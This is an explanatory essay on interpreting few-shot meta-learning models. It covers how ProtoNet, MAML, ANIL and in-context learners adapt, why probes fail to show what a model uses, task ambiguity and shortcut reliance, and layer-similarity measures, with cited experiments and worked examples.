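# Interpretability in meta-learning: finding out what few-shot models rely on, and correcting them

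## How few-shot models learn and where their knowledge is stored

Meta-learning trains a machine-learning model on many small tasks so that it can then learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples. The resulting few-shot models are useful where labelled data are scarce or new categories keep appearing. Their drawback, as Sandoval-Segura and Lawson (2022) described in *AutoProtoNet*, is that their representations are hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to know what a model has learned or to correct it in any meaningful way.

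Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020) had already complained in *Unraveling Meta-Learning* that researchers often treat the training routines as a black box and celebrate the resulting accuracy. Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues (2025) still called meta-learning "largely opaque" in *TLXML*. Part of this opacity is common to all neural networks, and the rest comes from how few-shot models learn, which spreads their knowledge over several places.

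### Episodes

An ordinary image classifier learns one fixed list of classes from a large collection of pictures, and adding a class usually means training it again. A few-shot model trains on small, self-contained classification tasks called episodes. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) describes the usual way to make one. The training program draws a few classes at random, such as cats and dogs, and then draws two groups of labelled pictures from those classes. The model learns the task from the first group, called the support set, and the program then tests it on the second, called the query set.

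Researchers call an episode "N-way K-shot" if it has N classes and K labelled support examples for each, or NK in all. A 5-way 1-shot task gives the model only five labelled pictures, one per class.

Under this scheme, even a modest dataset can provide many training tasks. The miniImageNet benchmark has 100 classes of 600 images each, which researchers commonly split into 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. The 64 training classes can form more than 7.6 million different sets of five classes. Test episodes use only the 20 test classes, none of which appear in training.

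Training episodes need not be the same size as test episodes. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) got better results by training models on 20 or 30 classes at a time before testing them on five. They guessed that the harder task forces the network to make finer distinctions.

### The two loops

Meta-training runs one loop inside another. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) separates the resulting knowledge into what all the tasks have in common and what is particular to one task. The meta-parameters, written here as $\omega$, store the common knowledge. Training over many tasks fixes their values, which every new task then shares.

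One round of training goes as follows.

1. The program draws an episode $T$ with support set $S_T$ and query set $Q_T$.
2. In the inner loop, an adaptation procedure $A$ combines the meta-parameters with the support set to give a model for this one task: $\theta_T = A(S_T, \omega)$.
3. The program runs the adapted model on the query set and computes the loss $L(\theta_T; Q_T)$, a number that grows as the predictions get worse.
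4. In the outer loop, the program changes $\omega$ slightly, in the direction that would have made the query loss smaller.

Over $M$ training tasks, the whole procedure searches for

$$\hat\omega = \arg\min_{\omega} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{T=1}^{M} L\big(A(S_T,\omega);\, Q_T\big).$$

The fourth step separates this from the more familiar practice of training a network on a large dataset and fine-tuning it later. As Goldblum and colleagues explain, the outer loop differentiates through the adaptation, computing how a small change in $\omega$ would have altered the adapted model and, through that, the query loss. Because the formula measures only performance after adaptation, $\omega$ need not classify anything well by itself. This matters to anyone hoping to read a trained model's knowledge from the shared weights.

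When training ends, the outer loop stops and $\omega$ stays fixed. The user supplies a support set, the adaptation procedure $A$ runs, and the adapted model answers queries. Few-shot models differ mostly in what $A$ does, and therefore in what can be inspected afterwards.

### Adapting by computing prototypes

The simplest case is the Prototypical Network, or ProtoNet, which Snell and colleagues introduced. Its meta-parameters are the weights of an embedding network $f_\omega$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, the embedding. To adapt, the model embeds the support pictures and averages them class by class. If $S_k$ is the set of support examples of class $k$, the prototype of that class is

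$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_k} f_\omega(x_i).$$

The model embeds a query picture $x$ with the same network and measures its distance $d$ to each prototype. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities adding up to one, does the rest:

$$p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-d(f_\omega(x),c_k)\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\!\big(-d(f_\omega(x),c_{k'})\big)}.$$

Suppose a query lies at distances 1, 3 and 4 from three prototypes, which gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Distances of 101, 103 and 104 would give exactly the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between distances. A ProtoNet can therefore assign a high probability to one class even when a picture resembles none of them, and detecting this requires checking the distances themselves.

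With squared Euclidean distance there is a second way to read the model. Snell and colleagues expand the exponent:

$$-\|f_\omega(x)-c_k\|^2 = -f_\omega(x)^\top f_\omega(x) + 2c_k^\top f_\omega(x) - c_k^\top c_k.$$

The first term is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. This leaves a linear classifier on the embedding, with weights $w_k = 2c_k$ and offset $b_k = -c_k^\top c_k$. An ordinary network would learn these last-layer weights through long training on the class, whereas a ProtoNet computes them by averaging the embeddings of a few pictures.

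The embedding network stays fixed after training, and each new task changes only the prototypes. In the version that Sandoval-Segura and Lawson trained on miniImageNet, an embedding has 1,600 numbers. Everything the model has learned about a 5-way task therefore fits into five prototypes, or 8,000 numbers, however many support pictures went into them. A person can print these numbers, list the distances from a query to each prototype, or remove one support picture and see how the prototype changes. All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but it doesn't show what the 1,600 numbers stand for. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson object that a user has no intuitive way to tell what a prototype represents, and their own answer was a decoder that turns prototypes back into pictures.

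R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, which are closely related to ProtoNet, also keep the embedding network fixed during adaptation. Instead of averaging the support embeddings as ProtoNet does, they fit a linear classifier to them by solving a small optimisation problem. In all three, the task-specific knowledge is in a thin last layer on top of a large shared network.

### Adapting by changing the weights

In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, the meta-parameters are a complete set of starting weights, and adaptation is ordinary training cut very short. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, give the version with a single step:

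$$\theta_T = \omega - \alpha\,\nabla_{\omega} L(\omega; S_T).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\omega L$ records how the loss on the support set would respond to a small change in each weight, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The outer loop then moves the starting point itself, with a step size $\beta$ of its own:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \beta\,\nabla_{\omega}\sum_{T} L(\theta_T; Q_T).$$

Since $\theta_T$ already contains a gradient, the outer update needs the gradient of a gradient. Computing this takes a lot of memory and computing time, which is one reason MAML models take only a few adaptation steps, sometimes just one. Finn and colleagues describe MAML's aim as finding weights from which small changes produce large improvements on any task from the training distribution.

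The method is old for the field, but practitioners still use it. Hoppmann and Scholz point to applications in medicine, biomass energy and the diagnosis of faulty bearings. These are narrow problems, often with little data or computing power, that don't need a large general model.

MAML starts every task from the same weights. Any weight in the network may change during adaptation, so task knowledge has no separate place as it does in a ProtoNet. Subtracting the weights before adaptation from the weights after it gives the total change. If adaptation takes a single step, this change can be divided among the support pictures, because the support loss is a sum over examples and its gradient is therefore a sum too. With several steps the division is less clean, because each later gradient depends on the earlier steps. However, each picture's share has a value for every weight in the network,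 and no weight is labelled. Knowing how much a picture changed a given weight is therefore far from enough to identify which feature of the picture the model picked up.

### Adapting without changing any weights

Other few-shot models keep all their weights fixed and adapt in their activations, the temporary numbers a network computes between input and output.

An early example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next, and gave it its own observations, actions and rewards as input. The network's weights encode a learning algorithm, and its hidden state stores what that algorithm has learned about the current task. This works because, as Hoppmann and Scholz note, the hidden state persists across all the trials within a task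 and resets when a new task begins.

The same idea applies to classification. In *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017), the network receives each picture together with the label of the previous one. It has to hold a picture in memory until its label arrives, join the two, and use the pair later.

Language models do something similar with examples in a prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the term "in-context learning" for an inner loop within a single pass through the network. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that a few input-label pairs are enough for the model to label a new input without any update to its parameters. The outer loop is ordinary training on text, so there may be no list of episodes to go back to.

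Comparing such a model's weights before and after it sees the examples reveals nothing, because they don't change. A researcher can read the examples in the input and, with access to the network, record the activations at every layer, but there is no explicit adaptation rule to inspect. A person chose the adaptation procedure in ProtoNet (one line of algebra) and MAML (a gradient step), whereas here training produced it, and it exists only implicitly in $\omega$.

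A ProtoNet gives the same answer however the user orders the support set, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. A model that reads its examples as a sequence is not guaranteed to do so. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023) presents an image classifier of this type, whose independence from example order had to be built into the design and proved mathematically.

### Why an ordinary inspection falls short

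To find out what an ordinary classifier has learned about dogs, a researcher can examine the output unit for "dog", the weights leading into it, and the thousands of dog pictures in the training data. None of these is available for a class in a few-shot task. The class is new, so the training data contain no examples of it, and only the few pictures in the support set define it for the model.

The output units don't stand for fixed classes either. Output three may mean "snail" in one episode and "telephone" in the next. *Global Convergence and Generalization Bound of Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Deep Neural Nets* (2020) calls the order of labels within each task artificial and arbitrary. Researchers often shuffle the labels deliberately, because if a class always carried the same label, the model could memorise the answer and ignore the support set. The feature-label memory network is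 trained this way to stop its weights from slowly binding particular pictures to particular labels.

*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) measured how much that memorising lowers accuracy. The task was to judge from a photograph whether an object in a robot's claw was the right way round, given one example of each answer. MAML scored 72.5% when a single assignment of labels worked for all training tasks, and 83.1% when the researchers shuffled the labels across tasks. Shuffling makes the model learn properly, but it also removes the fixed label meanings that someone inspecting the model would have looked for.

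The last difficulty is that the behaviour has several causes at once. Written out in full, a prediction for a query $x$ is

$$f\big(x;\ A(S,\hat\omega)\big), \qquad \hat\omega \text{ depending on all the training tasks.}$$

Mitsuka and colleagues say that a meta-learned model is sensitive to both the support set at test time and the collection of tasks it trained on. There is good evidence for both claims.

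In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) tested how much a few-shot model's accuracy depends on the pictures in its support set. They kept the trained model and the classes fixed and replaced the support pictures one at a time, each with the candidate that lowered accuracy most. In one 5-way 1-shot task from CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small colour photographs, the model scored 73.5% with the first candidate picture of a snail. The worst snail picture lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and the worst red pepper picture then lowered it to 37%. After the search had gone through all five classes, accuracy was 2.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

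Across CIFAR-FS tasks of this size, ProtoNet averaged 63.80% accuracy with random support pictures, 5.06% with the worst and 84.88% with the best. The figures for MAML were 56.52%, 5.91% and 80.04%. The worst and best results are extremes found by a deliberate search, and Agarwal and colleagues say that the bad examples are not common. Increasing the number of examples to ten per class raised ProtoNet's worst case to 27.32%. But most of the damaging pictures looked like good examples of their class, so a person choosing by eye would have had little reason to reject them.

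An experiment by Goldblum and colleagues supports the other half of the claim. They held the adaptation procedure fixed and changed how the shared network was trained. They compared two networks of the same design, one meta-learned and one trained conventionally on all the classes at once, using ProtoNet's nearest-prototype rule to classify with both. On 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, the meta-learned network scored 47.89% and the conventionally trained one 28.77%. The meta-learned networks in their study also grouped each class more tightly in the embedding space, which should make the choice of support images matter less, though results from Agarwal and colleagues a year later suggest that it still matters a great deal.

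An error on a new class can thus come from the support pictures or the shared network, and the wrong answer looks the same either way. Changing the support pictures is easy to try, since it leaves $\hat\omega$ unchanged. If the error persists with every sensible choice of pictures, the cause probably lies in $\hat\omega$ and the tasks used to train it, where there is much more to search.

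## What it means to know what a model relies on

If an error persists whatever support pictures the user chooses, the next step is to find out what the shared network relies on. "Relies on" can mean several things, and a running example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of models that reach right answers for the wrong reasons, helps to separate them. A model has to sort photographs into landbirds and waterbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the data have water behind them. Someone who suspects that the model relies on the water could be asking any of four questions.

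1. What is encoded? The embedding may or may not contain information about the background. To find out, a researcher tries to read the background from the embedding.
2. What is used? The background is used if changing it changes the prediction. The evidence has to come from an intervention, such as putting the same bird in front of a forest.
3. Which training tasks did the reliance come from? The best evidence is a second model, trained without the suspected tasks. Because retraining is expensive, researchers often settle for an influence score, an estimate of how the model's behaviour would change if one training item counted for more or less.
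4. What rule turns the support examples into predictions? The model might compare a query with the average of each class, or copy the label of the most similar example. Queries on which the candidate rules disagree can show which one it follows.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. For instance, we can write down the rule a ProtoNet follows without knowing which features of an image its embedding responds to.

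The four answers also don't settle whether the reliance is a fault. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a user might want to sort the photographs by habitat, in which case the water would be the relevant feature and the bird a distraction. Calling a feature a shortcut therefore requires knowing the intended task, which the user of a few-shot model usually conveys only through a handful of examples.

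### Why a probe does not show use

Researchers usually find out what an embedding encodes by training a probe, which is a small classifier. They freeze the network, run it on pictures whose backgrounds are known, and train the probe to predict the background from the embedding alone. If the probe does better than chance on new pictures, the embedding contains information about the background.

Recovering information from a network's representation with a probe does not show that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as a measure of whether information is available, which is separate from whether it has any causal role. A representation can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

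In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer, and others on the same amount of ordinary text. They then used probes to predict the tense of new sentences from each network. For one network design, the probe scored 82.79% on the network that had no use for tense and 82.93% on the comparison network. Guessing would score 50%.

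Much of this information came from the ready-made word embeddings the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random ones, the two scores fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still almost equal. In an artificial task where only the first letter of each string mattered, they also inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still tell which strings contained a "c" considerably more often than chance, even when they used a smaller probe.

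An image network's layers contain some information about the input even before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed networks with random weights and could read an object's colour perfectly from the upper layers. When they used pictures of a large letter made of small ones, a probe on one layer of an untrained network could identify the large letter, or the small one, more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A high probe score may therefore have nothing to do with training, so it needs to be compared with the score from an untrained copy of the same network.

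Training made the feature that a network had to classify easier to read and the irrelevant features harder to read, though they could still be read with above-chance accuracy. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was almost perfectly readable after training, while shape was much less readable. A large rise in readability over the untrained baseline is a reasonable hint about what training favoured, but it doesn't show what drives a particular prediction.

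One common response is to keep the probe simple. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that researchers have thought a linear probe reveals features the network itself uses, whereas a more complex one might find features it does not. But even a linear probe has advantages over a few-shot model. The probe learns from perhaps thousands of labelled pictures and can amplify a faint signal enough to use it, while a ProtoNet has only five or ten pictures and uses the distances in its embedding as they are.

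Negative probing results can be more informative than positive ones. If a capable probe cannot detect the background in an embedding, a classifier that uses that embedding is unlikely to depend on the background. A weak probe would not support this conclusion, because it can miss information that is there.

### What an intervention adds

*Representation biases* (2025) combines the two kinds of evidence into one test. A pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern, and if altering the pattern changes behaviour as expected. Passing both parts justifies saying that the information is encoded and used.

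Researchers can alter either the picture or its embedding. Edits to the picture are easier to interpret, but pasting in a new background may introduce other changes, such as a visible edge around the bird. Editing the embedding changes the representation directly, but may remove more than the intended feature. Ravichander and colleagues conclude from this that if a model keeps its accuracy after a property is removed, it did not need that property. A drop in accuracy is less conclusive, because the property may have mattered or the edit may have damaged something else.

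What a few-shot model uses can change from one task to the next. In *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes*, Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2020) describe a photograph of a smiling person in glasses, which belongs with other people in glasses in one episode and with other smiling people in another. A network that handles both episodes must encode both attributes, and the support set determines which one matters. A test of what the model uses therefore applies to a trained network together with a particular support set. Probes are useful for finding out what the embedding could supply to a future task.

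### Why the examples do not settle the task

The support set shows which attribute matters only if it rules out the alternatives, and often it doesn't. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) calls this task ambiguity, meaning that the examples do not single out the task the user had in mind. It treats shortcut learning as one form of the problem, as when a watermark in the corner separates the classes of training pictures just as well as the objects do.

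A rough count shows how common such accidents should be. Take a 2-way K-shot task, which has $2K$ support pictures, and an irrelevant yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the picture contains a fence. Suppose the attribute is a coin toss in each picture. It separates the classes perfectly if every picture of one class has it and every picture of the other lacks it. A given arrangement of $2K$ coin tosses has probability $(1/2)^{2K}$, and two arrangements qualify, since either class could be the one with the fences:

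$$P(\text{perfect separation}) = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2K}.$$

A photograph has many attributes of this kind. If it has 1,000 and they are all independent, the expected number that separate the classes is 1,000 times this probability.

| Examples per class | Chance that one irrelevant attribute separates the classes | Expected number among 1,000 | Chance for an attribute found in 90% of one class and 10% of the other |
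|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 500 | 82% |
| 5 | 1 in 512 | about 2 | 35% |
| 10 | 1 in 524,288 | about 0.002 | 12% |

With one picture per class, about 500 irrelevant attributes fit the examples as well as the intended one does. With five per class, about two do, and with ten there are usually none, so adding examples is a good way to rule out attributes that fit purely by chance.

Additional examples help much less when an attribute really does accompany a class, as water accompanies waterbirds. The last column of the table is for an attribute that appears in 90% of one class and 10% of the other. The probability that it perfectly separates the two classes in a support set with $K$ examples per class is $0.81^K + 0.01^K$. Even with ten examples per class, about one support set in eight contains no exception to the pattern. A deliberately chosen picture of a waterbird on land may help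 more than several additional pictures of waterbirds on water.

Real attributes are neither independent nor evenly split, so the count is only a guide. Ren and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of faces. They gave a simple classifier the correct attributes of every face, so none of its errors could come from misreading a picture. It scored 91.07% with five positive and five negative examples, and 98.16% with 20 of each. They attribute the shortfall mainly to ambiguity, though some of it may come from fitting any classifier to so few examples.

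The model still has to give an answer, and an ordinary few-shot model gives only one. In *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) made support sets of faces in which the five positive examples shared three attributes. The task was supposed to depend on two of them, so three pairs fitted the examples. They matched each adapted model to the pair it followed most closely. MAML always settled on a single pair, with 89% accuracy.

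That accuracy covers only the pair that MAML happened to match, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would serve a user who meant one of the other two. Finn and colleagues proposed a version that adds noise to the adaptation to produce several models from the same support set. These models covered 1.94 of the three possible pairs on average, with 87.8% accuracy. When they disagree about a query, the user learns that the examples are ambiguous.

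### How earlier training makes the choice

If the support set fits several rules and the model follows one, something other than the support set must have determined which one. In a few-shot model this is mostly the training on earlier tasks, which the user cannot see because it happened before the support set existed.

Ren and colleagues built a small artificial problem that makes the process visible. Each example was a mixture of ten yes-or-no attributes plus some noise, and in each episode two of the attributes determined the label. Training episodes used only the first five attributes, and test episodes used only the other five. A ProtoNet with a linear embedding scored 100% on the training tasks and 51% on the test tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

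The embedding had erased the five attributes that training never rewarded. During training, those attributes could only suggest false explanations of the support set, so the network did better without them. In a comparison problem, each class had a single attribute of its own, which removed the ambiguity. Erasing attributes would not have helped there, and the network scored 99% on the test tasks.

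This was a linear model with independent attributes, and real networks are more complicated. On the face photographs, a ProtoNet given 20 examples per class scored 87.12% on tasks defined by attributes from its training and 75.09% on tasks defined by new ones. The drop is large, but the model still classified most examples correctly. Its training had made some distinctions harder to learn, and a user could not have seen this from the support pictures or the averaging formula.

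Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, found a way to tell which of two rules a language model relies on. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples that fitted both rules equally well. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for the opinion or the subject. They then tested the models on texts for which the two rules disagreed, such as favourable restaurant reviews.

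If $D$ is a set of such texts, $f$ the model and $h$ one of the rules, the score for that rule is the share of texts on which the model agrees with it:

$$\text{accuracy}_h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=h(x)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one for each agreement and zero otherwise. Because the rules disagree on every text in $D$, their scores always add up to one. Scores near 0.5 mean that the model has no clear preference.

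Both versions of GPT-3 generally followed the opinion expressed in a review. But when judging whether one sentence follows from another, the basic version tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, while the version trained further to follow instructions relied on meaning. The examples could not account for this difference, so it must have come from training. These models are old, and current ones may not have the same preferences. The test needs only the model's answers, so it works equally well on a ProtoNet or a MAML model.

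### Two models with the same accuracy

A ProtoNet small enough to work out by hand shows why such a test is necessary. Suppose that an embedding has just two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. The support pictures show object A on one kind of background and object B on another, and the prototypes are

$$c_A = (1,3), \qquad c_B = (-1,-3).$$

The query is $(1,-3)$, an A object on B's background. Its squared distances to the prototypes are

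$$d_A = (1-1)^2+(-3-3)^2 = 36, \qquad d_B = (1+1)^2+(-3+3)^2 = 4.$$

The query is closer to B, so the model calls it B.

Another model is identical except that its embedding network multiplies the background number by 0.1. The prototypes become $(1,0.3)$ and $(-1,-0.3)$, and the query becomes $(1,-0.3)$. The squared distances are 0.36 to A and 4 to B, so this model classifies the same picture as A.

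The difference between the two distances, $d_B - d_A$, is the sum of each feature's contribution, and a positive total favours A. In the full-background model, the object contributes $+4$ and the background $-36$, for a total of $-32$. In the reduced-background model, the object also contributes $+4$ but the background only $-0.36$, for a total of $+3.64$. If the network multiplies the background by a factor $s$, the total is $4-36s^2$, so the answer changes from A to B once $s$ exceeds one third.

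Both models score 100% on a test of matched queries, which show an A object on A's background or a B object on B's. A probe can't distinguish the models either, because the sign of the second number identifies the background perfectly in both, and shrinking a number doesn't change its sign. Both models also classify by nearest prototype and learned from the same support pictures. They differ only in their embedding networks, and so in how those networks were trained.

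When the background of a query showing an A object is changed, the full-background model switches its answer from A to B. The reduced-background model still answers A, but the probability it gives to A drops from 98.7% to 97.4%, so it uses the background too. Reliance is a matter of degree, and a practitioner has to decide how much would be harmful.

Ordinary test sets contain a few mismatched pictures, but an average score can easily hide failures on them. If 5% of the queries were mismatched, the full-background model would fail on all of them but still score 95%, and so look like a slightly worse classifier. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, argue that random test episodes can favour models that depend on shortcuts, because the shortcut holds for most pictures.

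Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to choose the pictures deliberately. If the support set shows blue vases and green bowls, a green vase makes a good query, because a model that relies on colour would classify it as a bowl. They use a separate image-captioning model to find such pictures in existing datasets, so nobody has to label every attribute by hand.

In the two-number example, we would correct the model by shrinking the background number. That is easy only because we are told which number it is, whereas the 1,600 numbers in the miniImageNet embedding are unlabeled.

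### Which check to run first

It makes sense to start with the easy checks and use each result to narrow the next search. If changing the water has no effect on the predictions, searching thousands of training tasks for the origin of a reliance on water is a waste of effort. A probe is most useful when there is already a particular feature to look for.

Results may also hold only for the trained copy that produced them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one language model's internal workings applies to another. He compared copies of the same models trained from different random starting points. Components that attend to the preceding word appeared at similar stages of training, but their position in the network varied more. It is therefore safer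 to repeat the checks after retraining a few-shot model than to assume the old results still apply.

| Practical question | Check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do my examples identify the task I mean? | Look for other features that separate the support pictures, and add examples that break the pattern | Which of the remaining features the model will use |
| What did the model change when it learned this task? | Compare its prototypes, weights or activations with and without the support set | What the changed numbers stand for |
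| Does it rely on the background or another shortcut? | Compare accuracy on matched and mismatched episodes | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |
| Is the suspected feature in the embedding at all? | Train a probe, and compare it with one trained on an untrained copy of the network | Whether any prediction uses the feature |
| What drove this particular prediction? | Change parts of the query or replace support pictures, then run the model again | Whether other predictions have the same cause |
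| Which training tasks led to this behaviour? | Compute influence scores, then retrain without the highest-scoring tasks if the cost allows | Which feature of those tasks mattered |
| What rule does it apply to its examples? | Give it examples that fit two rules, and test it on queries where the rules disagree | Rules that were not among the candidates |

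## Checking what adaptation changes inside the model

A ProtoNet keeps its embedding network fixed, but adaptation in a MAML model may change any weight. A practitioner would therefore have to examine the early and middle layers again for every task, unless adaptation hardly changes them. In that case, one examination of what they encode is enough for all tasks, and anything they encode about backgrounds was learned before the model was adapted to the support set.

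Researchers call the last layer of a classifier the head and everything before it the body. The head of a MAML model has to change, because its outputs stand for different classes in each task. The open question is how much the body changes and whether the change matters.

### Freezing layers and comparing activations

The check has two parts, which can use the same trained model and the same test episodes.

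1. Adapt the model to each support set in the normal way, and record its accuracy on the query set.
2. Repeat this with the first layer frozen, so that adaptation cannot alter its weights. Then freeze the first two layers, then three, until only the head adapts.
3. Choose one fixed collection of pictures, and record every layer's activations on it before and after normal adaptation.
4. For each layer, compute a similarity score between the two sets of activations, and average the scores over many episodes.

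Freezing a layer is an intervention that tests whether adaptation has to change that layer. If accuracy stays the same, it does not. The similarity score measures only how much the layer changed, and a large change can leave every answer the same, while a slight one can be enough to alter an answer.

The scores also need baselines, such as the score between two copies of the model trained from different random weights and the score between the trained model and an untrained one.

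### What the similarity measures ignore

Let $X$ be a table of a layer's activations before adaptation, with one row per picture and one column per unit, and let $Y$ be the same table after adaptation. Subtracting $Y$ from $X$ is a poor way to compare them because two layers can hold the same information in different units. Three common measures account for this in different ways.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible:

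$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb).$$

CCA then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations into a score between 0 and 1. Because the weights $a$ and $b$ can take any value, rescaling a feature doesn't change the score. CCA needs many more rows than columns, because with few pictures it can find perfect correlations by chance.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does take account of size. In its linear version, after subtracting each column's mean, the score is

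$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA ignores rotations and any rescaling of the whole layer. Features that vary a lot dominate the score, so a small but important feature can change almost unnoticed.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between each pair of pictures in $X$ and again in $Y$, then computes the correlation between the two lists of distances. If Spearman's correlation is used, only the order of the distances matters.

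The two-number ProtoNet from the previous section shows how much the choice matters. We can compare the full-background model with the one that multiplies the background number by 0.1, using four pictures that combine both objects with both backgrounds. The two models classify an A object on B's background differently.

| Measure | What it ignores | Similarity of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Stretching or shrinking of individual features | 1.00 |
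| CKA | Rotation, and rescaling of the whole layer | 0.20 |
| RSA (Spearman) | The size of distances, as long as their order stays the same | 0.50 |

CCA rates the models as identical because it can undo the shrinking, even though the shrinking is what changes the answer. All three scores also depend on which pictures are used in the comparison. If every picture had the same background, none of the scores could detect a change in how the network represents backgrounds.

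### Feature reuse in MAML

When MAML appeared in 2017, its success had two possible explanations. Its starting weights might allow rapid learning, in which a few gradient steps change the representations substantially, or they might already contain good features that each task could reuse almost unchanged. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) ran both parts of the check in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*. They trained a network of four convolutional layers and a head on miniImageNet three times, each from different random weights, and adapted it to each test task with ten gradient steps.

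| Layers frozen during adaptation | 5-way 1-shot accuracy | 5-way 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four (only the head adapts) | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Freezing the whole body lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points with one example per class and by 2.1 with five. Adapting the body therefore helped a little when there were more examples, but nearly all the benefit of adaptation came from the head.

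The similarity scores were consistent with this. CCA similarity between a layer before and after adaptation was above 0.9 for the convolutional layers and below 0.5 for the head. A score of 0.9 is high, since two MAML networks trained from different random weights averaged only 0.51. Raghu and colleagues found the same pattern a third of the way through training.

They then removed the body's adaptation altogether. Their method, ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), splits the meta-parameters into $\omega_{\text{body}}$ and $\omega_{\text{head}}$ and adapts only the head, in training as well as testing:

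$$\theta_T = \big(\omega_{\text{body}},\ \ \omega_{\text{head}} - \alpha\nabla_{\omega_{\text{head}}}L(\omega;S_T)\big).$$

ANIL scored 46.7% on the 1-shot tasks and 61.5% on the 5-shot tasks, close to MAML's 46.9% and 63.1%. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, it did slightly better than MAML. It also adapted and made predictions more than four times as fast as MAML. ANIL is also easier to inspect because, as in a ProtoNet, everything specific to a task is in one layer.

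Even the head was unnecessary at test time. Raghu and colleagues took a network trained with ANIL, discarded its head, and labelled each query by the cosine similarity between its embedding and those of the support images. This method reached 48.0% and 62.2% accuracy without any gradient steps. On these benchmarks, a practitioner can therefore examine the body of a MAML or ANIL model as an embedding network.

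### Why a stable layer is weak evidence by itself

In *Exploring the Similarity of Representations in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2021) questioned what the similarity scores prove. Using representational similarity analysis (RSA) on Omniglot tasks, they also found that adaptation changed early layers little and the last layer a lot. But they saw the same pattern at the very start of meta-training, when the network had no useful features to reuse.

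Goerttler and Obermayer then took the same network design with random weights and trained it for 200 steps as an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. Its early layers hardly changed either. They attribute the pattern partly to the learning task and partly to the network's architecture, suggesting that early layers receive smaller gradients because they are further from the output. Their experiment cannot separate these causes, but it shows that the pattern is not specific to MAML. One should expect early layers to remain highly similar after almost any short training run.

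This objection is weaker against the freezing results because of another comparison by Raghu and colleagues. They froze a body with random weights, adapted only a head on top of it, and got 32.1% on the 1-shot tasks, compared with 46.3% for the frozen MAML body. Neither body changed during adaptation, but only the MAML body contained features worth reusing. A practitioner who finds that the body can be frozen without loss should run this control too, because random features might be enough if the task is easy.

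Goerttler and Obermayer also found that a single adaptation step moved the early layers' representations further than 10,000 steps of meta-training did late in the run. They take this as a sign that some rapid learning happens in those layers as well. The two papers are compatible if the early layers move during adaptation but the movement adds little accuracy. As Goerttler and Obermayer say, the dispute depends partly on what counts as rapid learning, which has no agreed definition.

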